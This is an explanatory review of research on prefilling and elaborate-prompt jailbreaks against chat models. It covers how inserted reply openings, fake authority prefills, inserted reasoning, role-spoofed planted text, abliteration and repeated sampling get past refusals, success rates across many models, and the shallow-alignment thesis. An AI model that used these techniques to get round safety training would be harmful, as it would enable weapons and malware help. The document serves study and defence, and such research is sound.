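# Prefilling and Elaborate Prompts as Ways Past Refusals in Language Models

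## How a chat model produces a reply and learns to refuse

Large language models are programs that write text by predicting it. Companies build chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude on these models and train the assistants to refuse some requests, such as those for weapons instructions or working malware. A jailbreak is any input or intervention that gets a model to answer what it would otherwise refuse. Two common kinds require no retraining of the model. In prefilling, someone other than the model writes the first words of the reply, typically "Sure, here is", and the model continues from there. An elaborate prompt changes the request instead, surrounding it with role-play or fiction, or disguising it, so that the model does not refuse. Both exploit the way a chat model produces text.

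### One token at a time

A model reads and writes in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, write the distribution for the token at position $t$ as

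$$P_M(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the request and $y_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens of the reply so far. The model's earlier words therefore count as evidence about its next ones. A reply that has begun with an apology will probably go on to decline, and one that has begun with a list of ingredients will probably go on to a recipe.

Nothing in the formula requires that the model itself drew those earlier tokens. If someone else fixes the first $k$ of them as $\hat{y}_{1:k}$, the model simply starts one place later:

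$$y_{k+1} \sim P_M(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k})$$

That is all a prefill is, mathematically. The computation stays the same and only its input changes.

The draw also involves chance. A setting called temperature controls how much. Near zero, the software picks the most likely token almost every time, while at higher values it picks less likely tokens more often. So the same model can refuse a request on one try and answer it on the next, which matters a good deal for measurement.

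### A conversation is a single text

A chat model receives a conversation as one continuous sequence of tokens. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, a set of formatting rules called the chat template joins the messages end to end. It also inserts markers that show where each message starts and whether it belongs to the user, the assistant or the system (the operator's standing instructions). The choice of markers is arbitrary. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B descend from the same original model but use different markers, and either would perform drastically worse with the other's.

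To get a reply, the software adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn and lets the model continue. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

Users normally cannot type the markers because modern templates reserve special tokens for them. As Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, a user who types the same characters produces several ordinary tokens instead. A model could identify who is speaking from the last genuine marker, but in practice models also rely on style and content. Edelman and colleagues planted text that imitated both the markers and the style of a user in material an AI agent was reading. The agent carried out the planted task more than 95% of the time with every model tested except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the figure was 72.5%.

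A prefill needs no such forgery, because the inserted words sit inside the real assistant turn, exactly where the model's own would be. The sequence holds no record of who wrote them. Recent models can still tell the difference to some extent, because a model's own text is more predictable to it than other people's. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of models' predictions, meaning how widely they spread probability over possible next tokens. In chat-tuned models, entropy was three to four times lower on text the model had written itself. The untuned model they tested showed no such gap.

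Some models, when asked, can also distinguish their own text from inserted text. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted text that argued against a model's stable preferences on trivial questions, such as indie games or blockbusters, and then asked the model whether it had written everything in its turn. Claude Opus 4.5 disowned the inserted text in 9–35% of cases, depending on its position, and never disowned its own text. Stronger questioning raised detection of tampered reasoning to 95%. But when the inserted text opened the answer, the model flagged it and still went along with it in 28% of trials.

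### From base model to assistant

Developers first train a base model only to predict the next token across a huge body of text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introduction for researchers, explains that a base model treats an instruction as text to complete, so it might well follow a question with more questions. It also reproduces whatever patterns its training text contained, including toxic ones.

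Turning a base model into an assistant takes further training, usually in stages. In supervised tuning, the model learns to imitate good responses to instructions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they would prefer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this last step usually penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference model. The same textbook traces the standard recipe to OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, whose answers people preferred to those of much larger base models. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the scoring model and trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

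Models learn to refuse in these same ways. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes preference pairs in which the preferred response to a harmful request was a refusal. The developers considered pairing human-written refusals with the model's own answers, but instead instructed the model to generate refusals and trained it to prefer those. Such examples tend to be a minority of the training data. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), which studied how different tuning methods produce refusal, trained three base models on 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts.

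Safety tuning works very well on plain requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two small models before and after tuning. The base version of Meta's Llama-2-7B gave harmful output for 68.6% of them, and the chat version for none. For Google's Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 2.1%. 96.1% of the Llama chat model's replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues interpret this uniformity as a sign of shallow alignment, in which safety tuning changes the model's predictions mainly for the first few tokens of a reply.

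These steps change which responses are likely. None is designed to delete what the base model learned about the subject of a refused request. They can use only the examples that developers thought to include. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that one limit of supervised instruction tuning is that its data was almost entirely in English.

### The reasoning stage

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning is part of the same text sequence as the answer, but has its own markers. In the format that OpenAI (2025) published for its gpt-oss models, the reasoning goes into an "analysis" channel and the answer into a "final" channel. OpenAI did not train the analysis channel to the same safety standards as the final channel, and advises developers not to show its contents to users.

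The answer depends on everything before it, so the reasoning can change whether a model refuses. A prefill can also go in the reasoning instead of the answer. In Hugging Face's software, prefilling the answer closes the reasoning section first, so the model can't add to it, while prefilling the reasoning leaves the section open, and the model continues the reasoning from text it did not write.

### What prefilling is for

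Most prefilling has nothing to do with refusals. Programs that call a language model often need output in a fixed data format, such as JSON, and a friendly opening sentence breaks them. Starting the reply with an opening brace solves the problem. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended this, along with prefilling a character's name in brackets to keep a role-play consistent over a long conversation. *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)*, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives a similar example for computer code.

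Mistral, a French company, lists more uses for prefilling in *Prefix Use Cases*. In one example, a model kept switching out of French until its reply was prefilled with a short French opening. In another, a three-word prefix replaced a whole paragraph of instructions. Mistral also proposes prefilling as a defence, because a model is harder to misuse when its reply already begins with a promise to be careful. It acknowledges in a closing note that the same principle can make a model answer where it would normally refuse.

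Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists avoiding unnecessary refusals among the common reasons developers prefilled replies, along with resuming interrupted replies and skipping introductions. The page now explains what to do instead, because Anthropic's models from Claude 4.6 onward reject prefilled replies.

### Who controls what

How much of the token sequence a person can write depends on how they reach the model. Someone using a chat app writes only the user's turns, while the app supplies the markers, the operator's instructions and the start of the reply. To get past a refusal, that person can only try an elaborate prompt or ask again.

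A developer who pays for access through a programming interface (an API) can also write the system message and adjust settings such as temperature where the provider offers them. Developers submit the conversation history themselves, so they can invent earlier assistant turns. The provider decides whether they can also prefill the current reply. DeepSeek's interface allows this as a beta feature and, according to DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API*, accepts a prefill for the reasoning as well. The provider still runs the model, though, and can put separate filters on its inputs and outputs.

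These limits don't apply to an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. The user runs the software and so decides every token the model sees, including the real markers. Struppek and colleagues point out that outside filters don't help, since the user can switch them off. Only the resistance that training put into the weights remains, which is why most research on prefilling uses open-weight models. The user can also edit the parameters to remove refusal altogether, producing a so-called abliterated model.

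### Counting successes

Researchers compare jailbreaks by attack success rate: the share of harmful requests that yield a harmful answer under a given method, as scored by a stated judge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the usual version as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{some try } t \le K \text{ has } J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\right]$$

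for $n$ requests $q_i$, up to $K$ replies $y_{it}$ to each, and a judge $J$ that marks every reply 1 or 0. The number looks like a property of the attack. It depends at least as much on the judge, the requests and $K$.

An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models and scored them in several ways. Translating requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu, succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a judge that only checks for stock refusal phrases. A language model that graded whether the replies were specific and convincing scored the same attack at 2.7%. One reason for the gap is that some replies just translated the request back into English, which neither refuses nor helps. This was true of 31 of the 50 final replies they reviewed from one model. A third judge, a trained classifier,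 was more lenient than the grading model on the translation attack, scoring it at 62.7%, but stricter on a science-fiction attack, which it scored at zero and the grading model scored at 37.3%.

Even a fairly accurate judge can mislead. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that if the true success rate is $\alpha$, the expected measured rate for a single try is

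$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes the judge catches and FPR the share of failures it wrongly passes. Take two models that both truly fail half the time, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. If its mistakes on one model are mostly false alarms and on the other mostly misses, it can report 60% for the first and 46% for the second.

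Chouldechova and colleagues looked at a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts. Without a jailbreak, the most cautious model had complied 31% of the time and the least cautious 52%. Some of the prompts asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. Ten were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, but the researchers judged that only one clearly did.

The number of tries may be the easiest of these to overlook. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. A 1% chance per try becomes about 60% over 90 tries and 98% over 392. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for their own method and 31% for a rival, but their method used the best of 392 replies to each request, while the rival had only one.

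Simply repeating a request is a strong attack. Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B each of the 160 prompts 50 times, with no jailbreak and at a high temperature, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreaks in the original study had reached 88% on that model. The mildness of some of the prompts must account for part of this, but Nguyen and colleagues found something similar with 50 requests from a different set and an ordinary temperature. After 100 tries at each request, they had at least one success on half of them according to their grading model, and on all of them according to the refusal-phrase judge.

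Success rates from different papers are therefore rarely comparable, and a rate means little without a baseline given the same number of tries. The prefilling study by Struppek and colleagues does better than most. It uses 179 unambiguously harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and counts a success only when two judges both rate the reply as strongly helpful for causing harm. Its highest figures count a request as a success if any prefill worked. Each of the 23 types of prefill gets five tries per request, so these figures reflect 115 tries, the same number given to the baseline without prefilling.

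## How prefilling works and how often it succeeds

A prefill fixes the first $k$ tokens of the reply to a request $x$ as $\hat{y}_{1:k}$, and the model samples only the rest. To see why this can matter so much, split the chance of a harmful reply according to how the reply opens. If $o$ ranges over all possible openings of $k$ tokens, and $H$ means that the whole reply is harmful, then

$$P(H \mid x) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid x)\,P(H \mid x, o)$$

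Safety tuning can reduce this sum by making compliant openings rare, which lowers the first factor, or by making the model break off even after a compliant opening, which lowers the second. A prefill replaces the sum with the single term $P(H \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k})$, so any protection from the first factor disappears.

Suppose a model opens with agreement in one reply out of a thousand, goes on to give a harmful answer in 80% of those cases, and never gives one otherwise. A bare request then succeeds 0.08% of the time and a prefilled one 80% of the time. If the model instead stopped before giving a harmful answer in 99 out of 100 of those cases, the rates would be 0.001% and 1%. The two versions look almost equally safe on bare requests, but prefilling reveals the difference because it measures how often the model gives a harmful answer once it has agreed. On the shallow-alignment view, most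 safety tuning works by making the model less likely to open with agreement.

### From optimised prompts to inserted words

Prefilling began as a shortcut for an attack published in 2023. That attack used automated search to find strings of characters that, when added to a request, made a model begin its reply with agreement. The search could take one to two hours per request. Later that year, Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues pointed out in *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks* that anyone running an open-weight model could skip the search and write the agreement at the start of the reply themselves.

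The researchers tested this with 485 harmful requests on two families of chat model, Llama-2 and Vicuna. By their own reading of the replies, the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 gave harmful content for 0.4% of the requests without a prefill. Prefilling a simple agreement raised that to 35%, and a prefill that continued into the first words of the answer raised it to 91%. They reasoned that a model has more trouble refusing once it is partway through a compliant sentence. For Vicuna 7B, an automated judge put the rate at about 85% with either kind of prefill.

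Prefilling also worked through some commercial interfaces. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) combined a prefill with an elaborate prompt and reports success on all 50 requests with five Claude models, although the judge overcounted successes on one of the models. Because the attack used both, the result doesn't show what the prefill contributed.

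In *Prefill-Based Jailbreak*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested prefills alone on six commercially served models, using 520 requests. A language model scored the replies. A single fixed prefill succeeded 91% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 57% on DeepSeek V3 and 49% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only 12% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When a second language model rewrote the prefill after each failure, the rate reached 99.6% on DeepSeek V3 but stayed below 23% on both Claude models. Some of the gain may come from the extra tries. Claude's replies often stopped after a few words, which Li and colleagues took as a sign that a separate filter was cutting them off. Adding an elaborate prompt raised the rates on all six models.

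### The FAR.AI study

These early studies each covered a handful of models and one or two kinds of prefill. In February 2026, Struppek and colleagues at the non-profit research institute FAR.AI published a much larger study, covering 50 open-weight models and settings from six developers, including Meta, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba (which makes Qwen). The 23 types of prefill range from plain agreement to false claims of authority, the opening of the answer itself, and deliberately scrambled text. Each type has five variants per request, most of them written for that request by an abliterated model.

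Both judges saw the request and the generated text but not the prefill. One scored how far the reply would help someone cause harm, from 0 to 5, and the other gave a yes or no. Struppek and colleagues put both on a scale from 0 to 1, took the lower score and counted a success at 0.8 or above. Write $S(r,a,v)=1$ if variant $v$ of type $a$ succeeds on request $r$, and let $R$ be the set of 179 requests. The study's two main measures are then

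$$\text{ASR}_{\text{best}} = \max_a \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \max_v S(r,a,v)$$

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \max_{a,v} S(r,a,v)$$

The first is the success rate of the best type of prefill, with five tries per request. The second is the share of requests for which at least one of the 115 prefills worked.

For the control, the researchers divided the 115 replies to each bare request into 23 groups of five and computed the same two measures, treating each group as if it were a type of prefill. This gives the control the same advantage from picking the best group afterwards.

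Across six large recent models, the best single type of prefill succeeded on over 90% of requests with Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Next Instruct and GPT-OSS, 74% with GLM-4.7, and about 32% with Qwen3-Next Thinking. The GPT-OSS figure is for prefills in the answer, after an empty reasoning stage. When a request counted as a success if any type of prefill worked, the rate approached 100% for nearly all the models and reached 75% for Qwen3-Next Thinking.

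### What repetition achieves by itself

Those last figures would be easy to misread without the control, in which the researchers repeated the requests without prefilling. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful reply to 83% of the requests in that control, so prefilling can add at most 17 percentage points to its any-type rate. If the tries were independent, an average success rate of only 1.5% per try could produce that 83%, and someone who made each request once would see the model refuse almost all of them.

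Other models show a much clearer effect. The table gives results for the Qwen3 family with the prefill at the start of the reasoning stage. All figures are percentages of the 179 requests.

| Model size (parameters) | Bare request, best group of five | Best single type of prefill | Bare request, any of 115 | Any of 115 prefills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 55.3 | 81.6 | 74.9 | 91.6 |
| 1.7 billion | 40.8 | 80.4 | 60.3 | 93.3 |
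| 4 billion | 14.0 | 74.3 | 31.8 | 92.2 |
| 8 billion | 17.9 | 68.7 | 41.9 | 95.0 |
| 14 billion | 16.2 | 55.3 | 40.2 | 96.1 |
| 30 billion | 11.2 | 53.1 | 23.5 | 89.9 |
| 32 billion | 27.9 | 81.6 | 65.9 | 97.8 |

The 32-billion model has the highest rate in the last column, but it also answers far more bare requests than the 30-billion one. Prefilling raises its any-type rate by only 32 points, against 66 for the smaller model. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reuses the 23 types in a study of defences and accounts for this difference in bare compliance. Its "prefill attack rate" is the model's compliance rate with the prefill minus its rate without, so it counts only compliance that the bare request would not have produced. But a model that already complies 90% of the time can't show a gain of more than 10 points, so giving both raw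 rates is more informative than giving either the difference or the prefilled rate alone.

In the control, prefilling also helped with base models, which have had no safety tuning and so presumably refuse little. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, the best group of five bare requests succeeded on 33.5% of the requests, and the best type of prefill succeeded on 89.4%. The gain more likely arises because a base model often continues a request with something other than an answer, while a prefill makes clear that an answer has begun. Some of the gain on tuned models could have the same cause, in which case not all of it comes from overcoming refusals.

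Struppek and colleagues also tested abliterated versions of three models, which had been edited to remove refusals, with five tries at each bare request. These versions complied with 98.3% of requests for GPT-OSS 120B, 91.6% for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 78.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. The last figure is only slightly above the 75% that Qwen3-Next Thinking reached under prefilling. The comparison is loose because the numbers of tries differ, but some of the model's failures under prefilling may have been replies that fell short of the judges' standard for reasons other than refusal.

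### Why the wording matters

A prefill that agreed to help without saying with what succeeded on an average of 19.6% of requests across the six large models. One that named the request reached 47.1%. The strongest types, which either gave the answer false authority or began the answer itself, averaged between 67% and 74%. Generic agreement and scrambled prefills did worst.

This pattern may arise because the openings differ in which continuations they leave likely. After a generic agreement, a model can still naturally offer a safe alternative or explain what it can't help with. An opening that names the forbidden subject rules out many of those continuations, and one that has started the answer rules out more. Scrambled text looks like nothing the model would write, so it probably gives weak evidence about what comes next.

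Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026), in *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*, offer a similar explanation based on where the inserted text stops. Many next tokens are plausible at the end of a sentence, including those that begin a refusal, while far fewer are plausible after an unfinished phrase. Brůna et al. didn't measure the token probabilities, so this remains a hypothesis. It also can't be the full explanation, because the generic and specific agreements in the FAR.AI study could both be complete sentences and still differed by more than 27 points.

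The effect of wording varies between models too. In *Sockpuppetting*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) compared three versions of the same agreement on three small models. A trivial formatting change raised the success rate from 61% to 98% on Qwen3-8B but made little difference on the other two. They suggest that models may "reject" prefills that differ too much from their usual style. None of the three models naturally began a reply with "Sure", even to a harmless request, so studies that use this standard opening may understate how well prefilling can work.

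### Why model size hardly matters

In the FAR.AI study, larger models were mostly no better than smaller ones at resisting prefilling. Any-type success rates were similar across sizes in the Llama 3, Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS families. In a later series of Qwen3 reasoning models, the larger ones were more vulnerable. Struppek and colleagues conclude that training data and tuning matter more than the number of parameters.

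The any-type measure reveals little about the effect of model size, though, because most of the models are close to its ceiling. The best-type rates in the table above have more room to vary. They fall from 82% at 0.6 billion parameters to 53% at 30 billion, then return to 82% at 32 billion. When the prefill opened the answer instead of the reasoning, the best type succeeded more often on the 8-billion model (89%) than on the 0.6-billion one (77%). These results don't clearly show that larger models are more resistant. Vega and colleagues had found such an effect in Llama-2, where the automated judge put the success rate of their stronger prefill at 66% for the 7-billion model and 51% for the 13-billion one, but they found none in Vicuna.

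Prefilling doesn't always work on very small models either. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) includes a test of models with one to two billion parameters on another set of harmful requests. Prefilling raised the success rate from 15% to 30% for a Llama model and from 6% to 20% for a Gemma model, but the rate fell from 30% to 27% for a Qwen model. FAR.AI found far larger effects at similar sizes. A likely reason is that its figures come from the best of 23 prefill types, with five variants each, but the different requests could also matter.

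### Prefills in the reasoning stage

A prefill for a reasoning model can go at the start of the reasoning or the start of the answer. The FAR.AI study mainly prefilled the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking, GLM-4.7 and the Qwen3 models typically wrote the harmful content in the reasoning, then often refused in the answer. The researchers counted these cases as successes because the reasoning contained organised instructions or working code. That is the right choice for open-weight models, whose users can read the reasoning, but it would overstate the danger of a service that hides it.

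GPT-OSS 120B was more resistant than most models. Only 25% of requests yielded a harmful reply with any of the 115 prefills placed in its reasoning stage. The model usually explained briefly why the request was not allowed and then refused. Its reasoning on borderline requests typically begins with a brief safety check, and it seems to do this even after an inserted opening. Qwen3-Next Thinking was also more resistant than most. Prefills tailored to how each model reasons overcame much of both models' resistance.

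*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that a model's internal state at the start of its reasoning already strongly indicates whether it will refuse or comply, and that later reasoning often has limited influence on the decision. If that holds for GPT-OSS, its safety check may reflect an earlier decision more than it produces one, and deliberation may explain less of its resistance than it seems to.

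### Smaller models and newer ones

The ICML workshop paper is a useful comparison because the attack it tests is so limited. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis used three easily generated prefills on 100 requests and counted a request as a success if any of the three worked. The success rates were 22% for Gemma-7B, 90% for Llama-3.1-8B and 99% for Qwen3-8B. They tried each prefill once per request, with random sampling turned off. Repeating a request without a prefill would have produced the same reply each time, so lucky retries can't explain the results. On a larger set of 520 requests, the rates were 27% for Gemma and 88% for Llama.

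All three models had refused at least 93% of the bare requests. Qwen3-8B seemed the least likely to comply with them, yet it was the easiest to get past with prefilling. As in the made-up example at the start, refusal on bare requests does little to predict what happens after a compliant opening.

Gemma-7B, by contrast, often continued the inserted opening briefly and then refused, sometimes incoherently. The other two models also did this, but less often. Although Gemma-7B resisted prefills, it was not robust in general. Andriushchenko and colleagues had used an optimised prompt in 2024 to succeed on all 50 of their requests with the same model.

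For more recent models, the best evidence comes from Brůna and colleagues (September 2026). They tested Gemini 3 Flash Preview, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 through their developers' interfaces, trying each of 100 requests once per condition. The prefill was either a fixed statement of agreement or one that named the request. In half of the conditions, they also inserted a complete piece of harmful reasoning written by an uncensored model. The table shows the percentage of requests that succeeded.

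| Condition | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare request | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed prefill | 78 | 19 | 1 |
| Prefill naming the request | 83 | 56 | 1 |
| Inserted reasoning only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Inserted reasoning and fixed prefill | 99 | 65 | 1 |
| Inserted reasoning and prefill naming the request | 97 | 76 | 0 |

Inserted reasoning had almost no effect alone, but it added between 14 and 46 points on the two vulnerable models when the answer was also prefilled. Prefills in the reasoning stage worked on most models in the FAR.AI study, which tested and scored them differently. FAR.AI inserted only an opening, let the model continue the reasoning and counted harmful text that appeared there, while Brůna and colleagues inserted finished reasoning and scored only what the model wrote afterwards. Many of the attempts FAR.AI counted as successes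 also ended in a refusal. Together, the studies suggest that a model's resistance in its reasoning is partly separate from its resistance in its answer, so a model that has gone along with a harmful plan can still refuse when it starts to address the user.

The three models also differed widely in how often they answered. Gemini 3 Flash Preview answered most requests after a single prefill, with Google's optional safety filters off, which is the default. DeepSeek V4 Flash fell in between. After a fixed prefill, it began a harmful answer and then stopped in 22% of cases, in addition to those it answered in full. Claude Haiku 4.5 never fully answered more than 1% of requests, though it partly answered 8% in one condition.

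It is uncertain why Haiku resists. Brůna and colleagues note that recent Claude models have some ability to recognise inserted text, and that Anthropic evaluates susceptibility to prefills. They did not test whether Haiku noticed the insertions, and Wang and colleagues had found that a Claude model could flag inserted text and still go along with it. Still, the result shows that a model can refuse nearly all requests of this kind after a compliant opening. Each test was a single try with a standard prefill, so the results are weaker evidence of how Haiku would respond to someone prepared to make hundreds of attempts.

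### How far to trust the rates

Every large study here relies on automated judges, and their scores differ. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the best type of prefill scored 91% according to one FAR.AI judge and 98% according to the other. When a reply counted only if both judges agreed on it, the best type scored 55%. Struppek and colleagues checked some replies by hand and found a few judging errors in each direction, but did not think these affected the overall trends.

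Judges can be too lenient or too severe. Vega and colleagues found that their automated judge had marked 31% of Llama-2's prefilled replies as safe even though the researchers considered them harmful, apparently because it gave too much weight to apologetic phrases. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis replaced their first judge after noticing a similar bias. Their final judge only checked whether the model had complied or refused, a lower standard than FAR.AI's requirement of substantial help. Brůna and colleagues scored all the replies with DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the models under test. One of the researchers rescored a single condition by hand and agreed with DeepSeek's scores 92% of the time.

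The choice of requests also limits the findings. Most of FAR.AI's requests ask for general information and need little reasoning. Struppek and colleagues did not test highly specialised technical questions. They expect prefilling to work on these too, but acknowledge that its success and the quality of the answers may differ. A capable model could also add the most to what a search engine provides on such questions.

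Nobody verified that the harmful answers were correct, because that would have required sensitive expertise. Struppek and colleagues expect most of them to be correct, since the same models are generally accurate on harmless questions. That is a reasonable guess, but Vega and colleagues noticed in 2023 that some "successful" replies were vague or possibly wrong. The problem is worse for the any-type figures, because someone would have to look through as many as 115 replies and recognise the useful one. The judges did this in the experiment, but a person who needed the model's help in the first place might not be able to.

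## Why refusal depends on the first words of the reply

The success of prefilling suggests that safety tuning changes how a model begins a reply much more than how it continues one. Qi and colleagues put forward this idea, the shallow-alignment thesis, in 2024. They call alignment deep if the model can recover from a harmful start.

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), a precursor to this idea, compared base and tuned models by checking how highly the base model ranked each token the tuned model chose. Qi and colleagues focused on refusals and argued that a single weakness helps explain several attacks: prefilling, optimised strings of characters, repeated sampling, and brief fine-tuning on harmful examples.

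### A toy example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a base model opens its reply to a harmful request with agreement 70% of the time. After such an opening, it gives a harmful answer 90% of the time, and after any other opening it never does. Its overall rate of harmful answers is

$$0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.63$$

Safety tuning then cuts the chance of a compliant opening to 0.01 but leaves the model's behaviour after such an opening as it was. The rate of harmful answers falls to

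$$0.01 \times 0.9 = 0.009$$

This is a 70-fold improvement, but a prefill that supplies the compliant opening brings the rate back to 0.9, the same rate the base model would have with that prefill.

Repeated sampling would also eventually get past the tuned model's refusals, as it does with real models. By varying the sampling settings, Qi and colleagues got Llama-2-7B-Chat to give harmful answers to 54.9% of their 330 requests, although it had answered none under normal settings.

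### Measuring where two models differ

To test whether real models resemble this example, one needs a measure of how far two models' predictions differ at each point in a reply. Qi and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Imagine someone who expects the next token to follow the base model's probabilities, when in fact it comes from the tuned model. The KL divergence is the average extra surprise that this person would experience. It is zero when the two models make identical predictions and has no upper limit. For position $k$ in a reply $y$ to a request $x$, it is

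$$D_k = \sum_{v} P_{\text{tuned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\ln \frac{P_{\text{tuned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{P_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary.

The toy example has only two options at each step. At the opening, the tuned model gives them probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99, and the base model 0.7 and 0.3. The divergence is therefore

$$0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.7} + 0.99 \ln\frac{0.99}{0.3} \approx 1.14$$

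After a compliant opening, both models give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so the divergence between them is zero, and tuning has changed only the first step.

Qi and colleagues needed harmful replies on which to compare base and tuned models, but the tuned models would rarely write them. So the researchers had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo answer 330 harmful requests. They then ran the base and tuned versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B over those answers and compared their predictions at every position. In both families, the predictions differed much more over the first few tokens than later.

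Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found a similar curve for Llama 3.1 8B. The divergence between the tuned and base models started at about 1.8 and fell to about 0.5, so the tuned model still differed from the base model.

Some of the drop probably has nothing to do with safety. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) notes that base and tuned models also converge over the course of ordinary replies, because a longer context leaves less room to disagree about what comes next. Bach and colleagues have data that allow a rough comparison. They counted the tokens that the base model rated more highly than the tuned model did. On harmful requests, the count fell from 45 near the start of the reply to 35 later on, and on harmless requests it fell from 30 to 25. The two models differed more on harmful requests throughout,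 but the relative decline was only slightly steeper there. (The base model in this comparison came from a newer release than the tuned one, which adds some noise.)

Bach and colleagues also tested whether the similarity to the base model matters. During generation, they lowered the scores of tokens that the base model favoured more than the tuned model did. The success rate of a four-token prefill dropped from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most general test scores changed by less than two points. But the intervention also raised the divergence to between 6 and 10 throughout the reply, several times the tuned model's normal peak. A strong push away from the base model therefore prevents harmful continuations, but it is less clear that the low divergence late in a normal reply allows them.

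### Forcing the opening in both directions

If the first words of a reply largely determine whether a model refuses, starting the reply with a refusal phrase should make even an untuned model safe. Qi and colleagues tested this by prefilling the replies of base models with five common refusal phrases. For three of those phrases, the table shows the percentage of the 330 requests that still got a harmful reply.

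| Opening supplied to the base model | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

When their replies began with the best refusal phrase, the base models, which had no safety training, were about as safe as the tuned models had been on plain requests. The base models had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who say they cannot do something usually don't do it.

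The differences between phrases fit this explanation. Many continuations are natural after an apology, including eventually a complete answer, while "I cannot" has fewer. Compliant prefills showed the same pattern in the FAR.AI study, where an opening that named the request worked much better than a generic agreement.

This experiment shows that tuning could make a model look safe just by making refusal phrases likely at the start, but not that tuning actually works this way. The evidence that it does comes from the divergence curves and from a reverse test, in which Qi and colleagues gave tuned models the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer and let them continue. Harmful output rose quickly from near zero to over 50%. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rate was 42.1% after 5 tokens, 51.5% after 10, 56.1% after 20 and 57.0% after 40.

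Most of the effect comes from the first five tokens, as the shallow-alignment thesis predicts, but the curve levels off well short of 100%. The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same requests without a harmful opening, and adding one would probably have raised that rate. If tuning had changed only how replies begin, the tuned model should have reached at least a similar rate after 40 tokens. It didn't, so some of its resistance must have survived.

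Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, provide more direct evidence that tuning affects later tokens. They started with abliterated models from three families, so that any safe behaviour had to come from their own training, and tuned them with standard DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe responses. Across 200 unsafe responses, they measured how much less likely each token had become. At positions 20 to 100, log-probability fell by an average of 3.3, which makes a typical token about 27 times less likely if the logarithms are natural.

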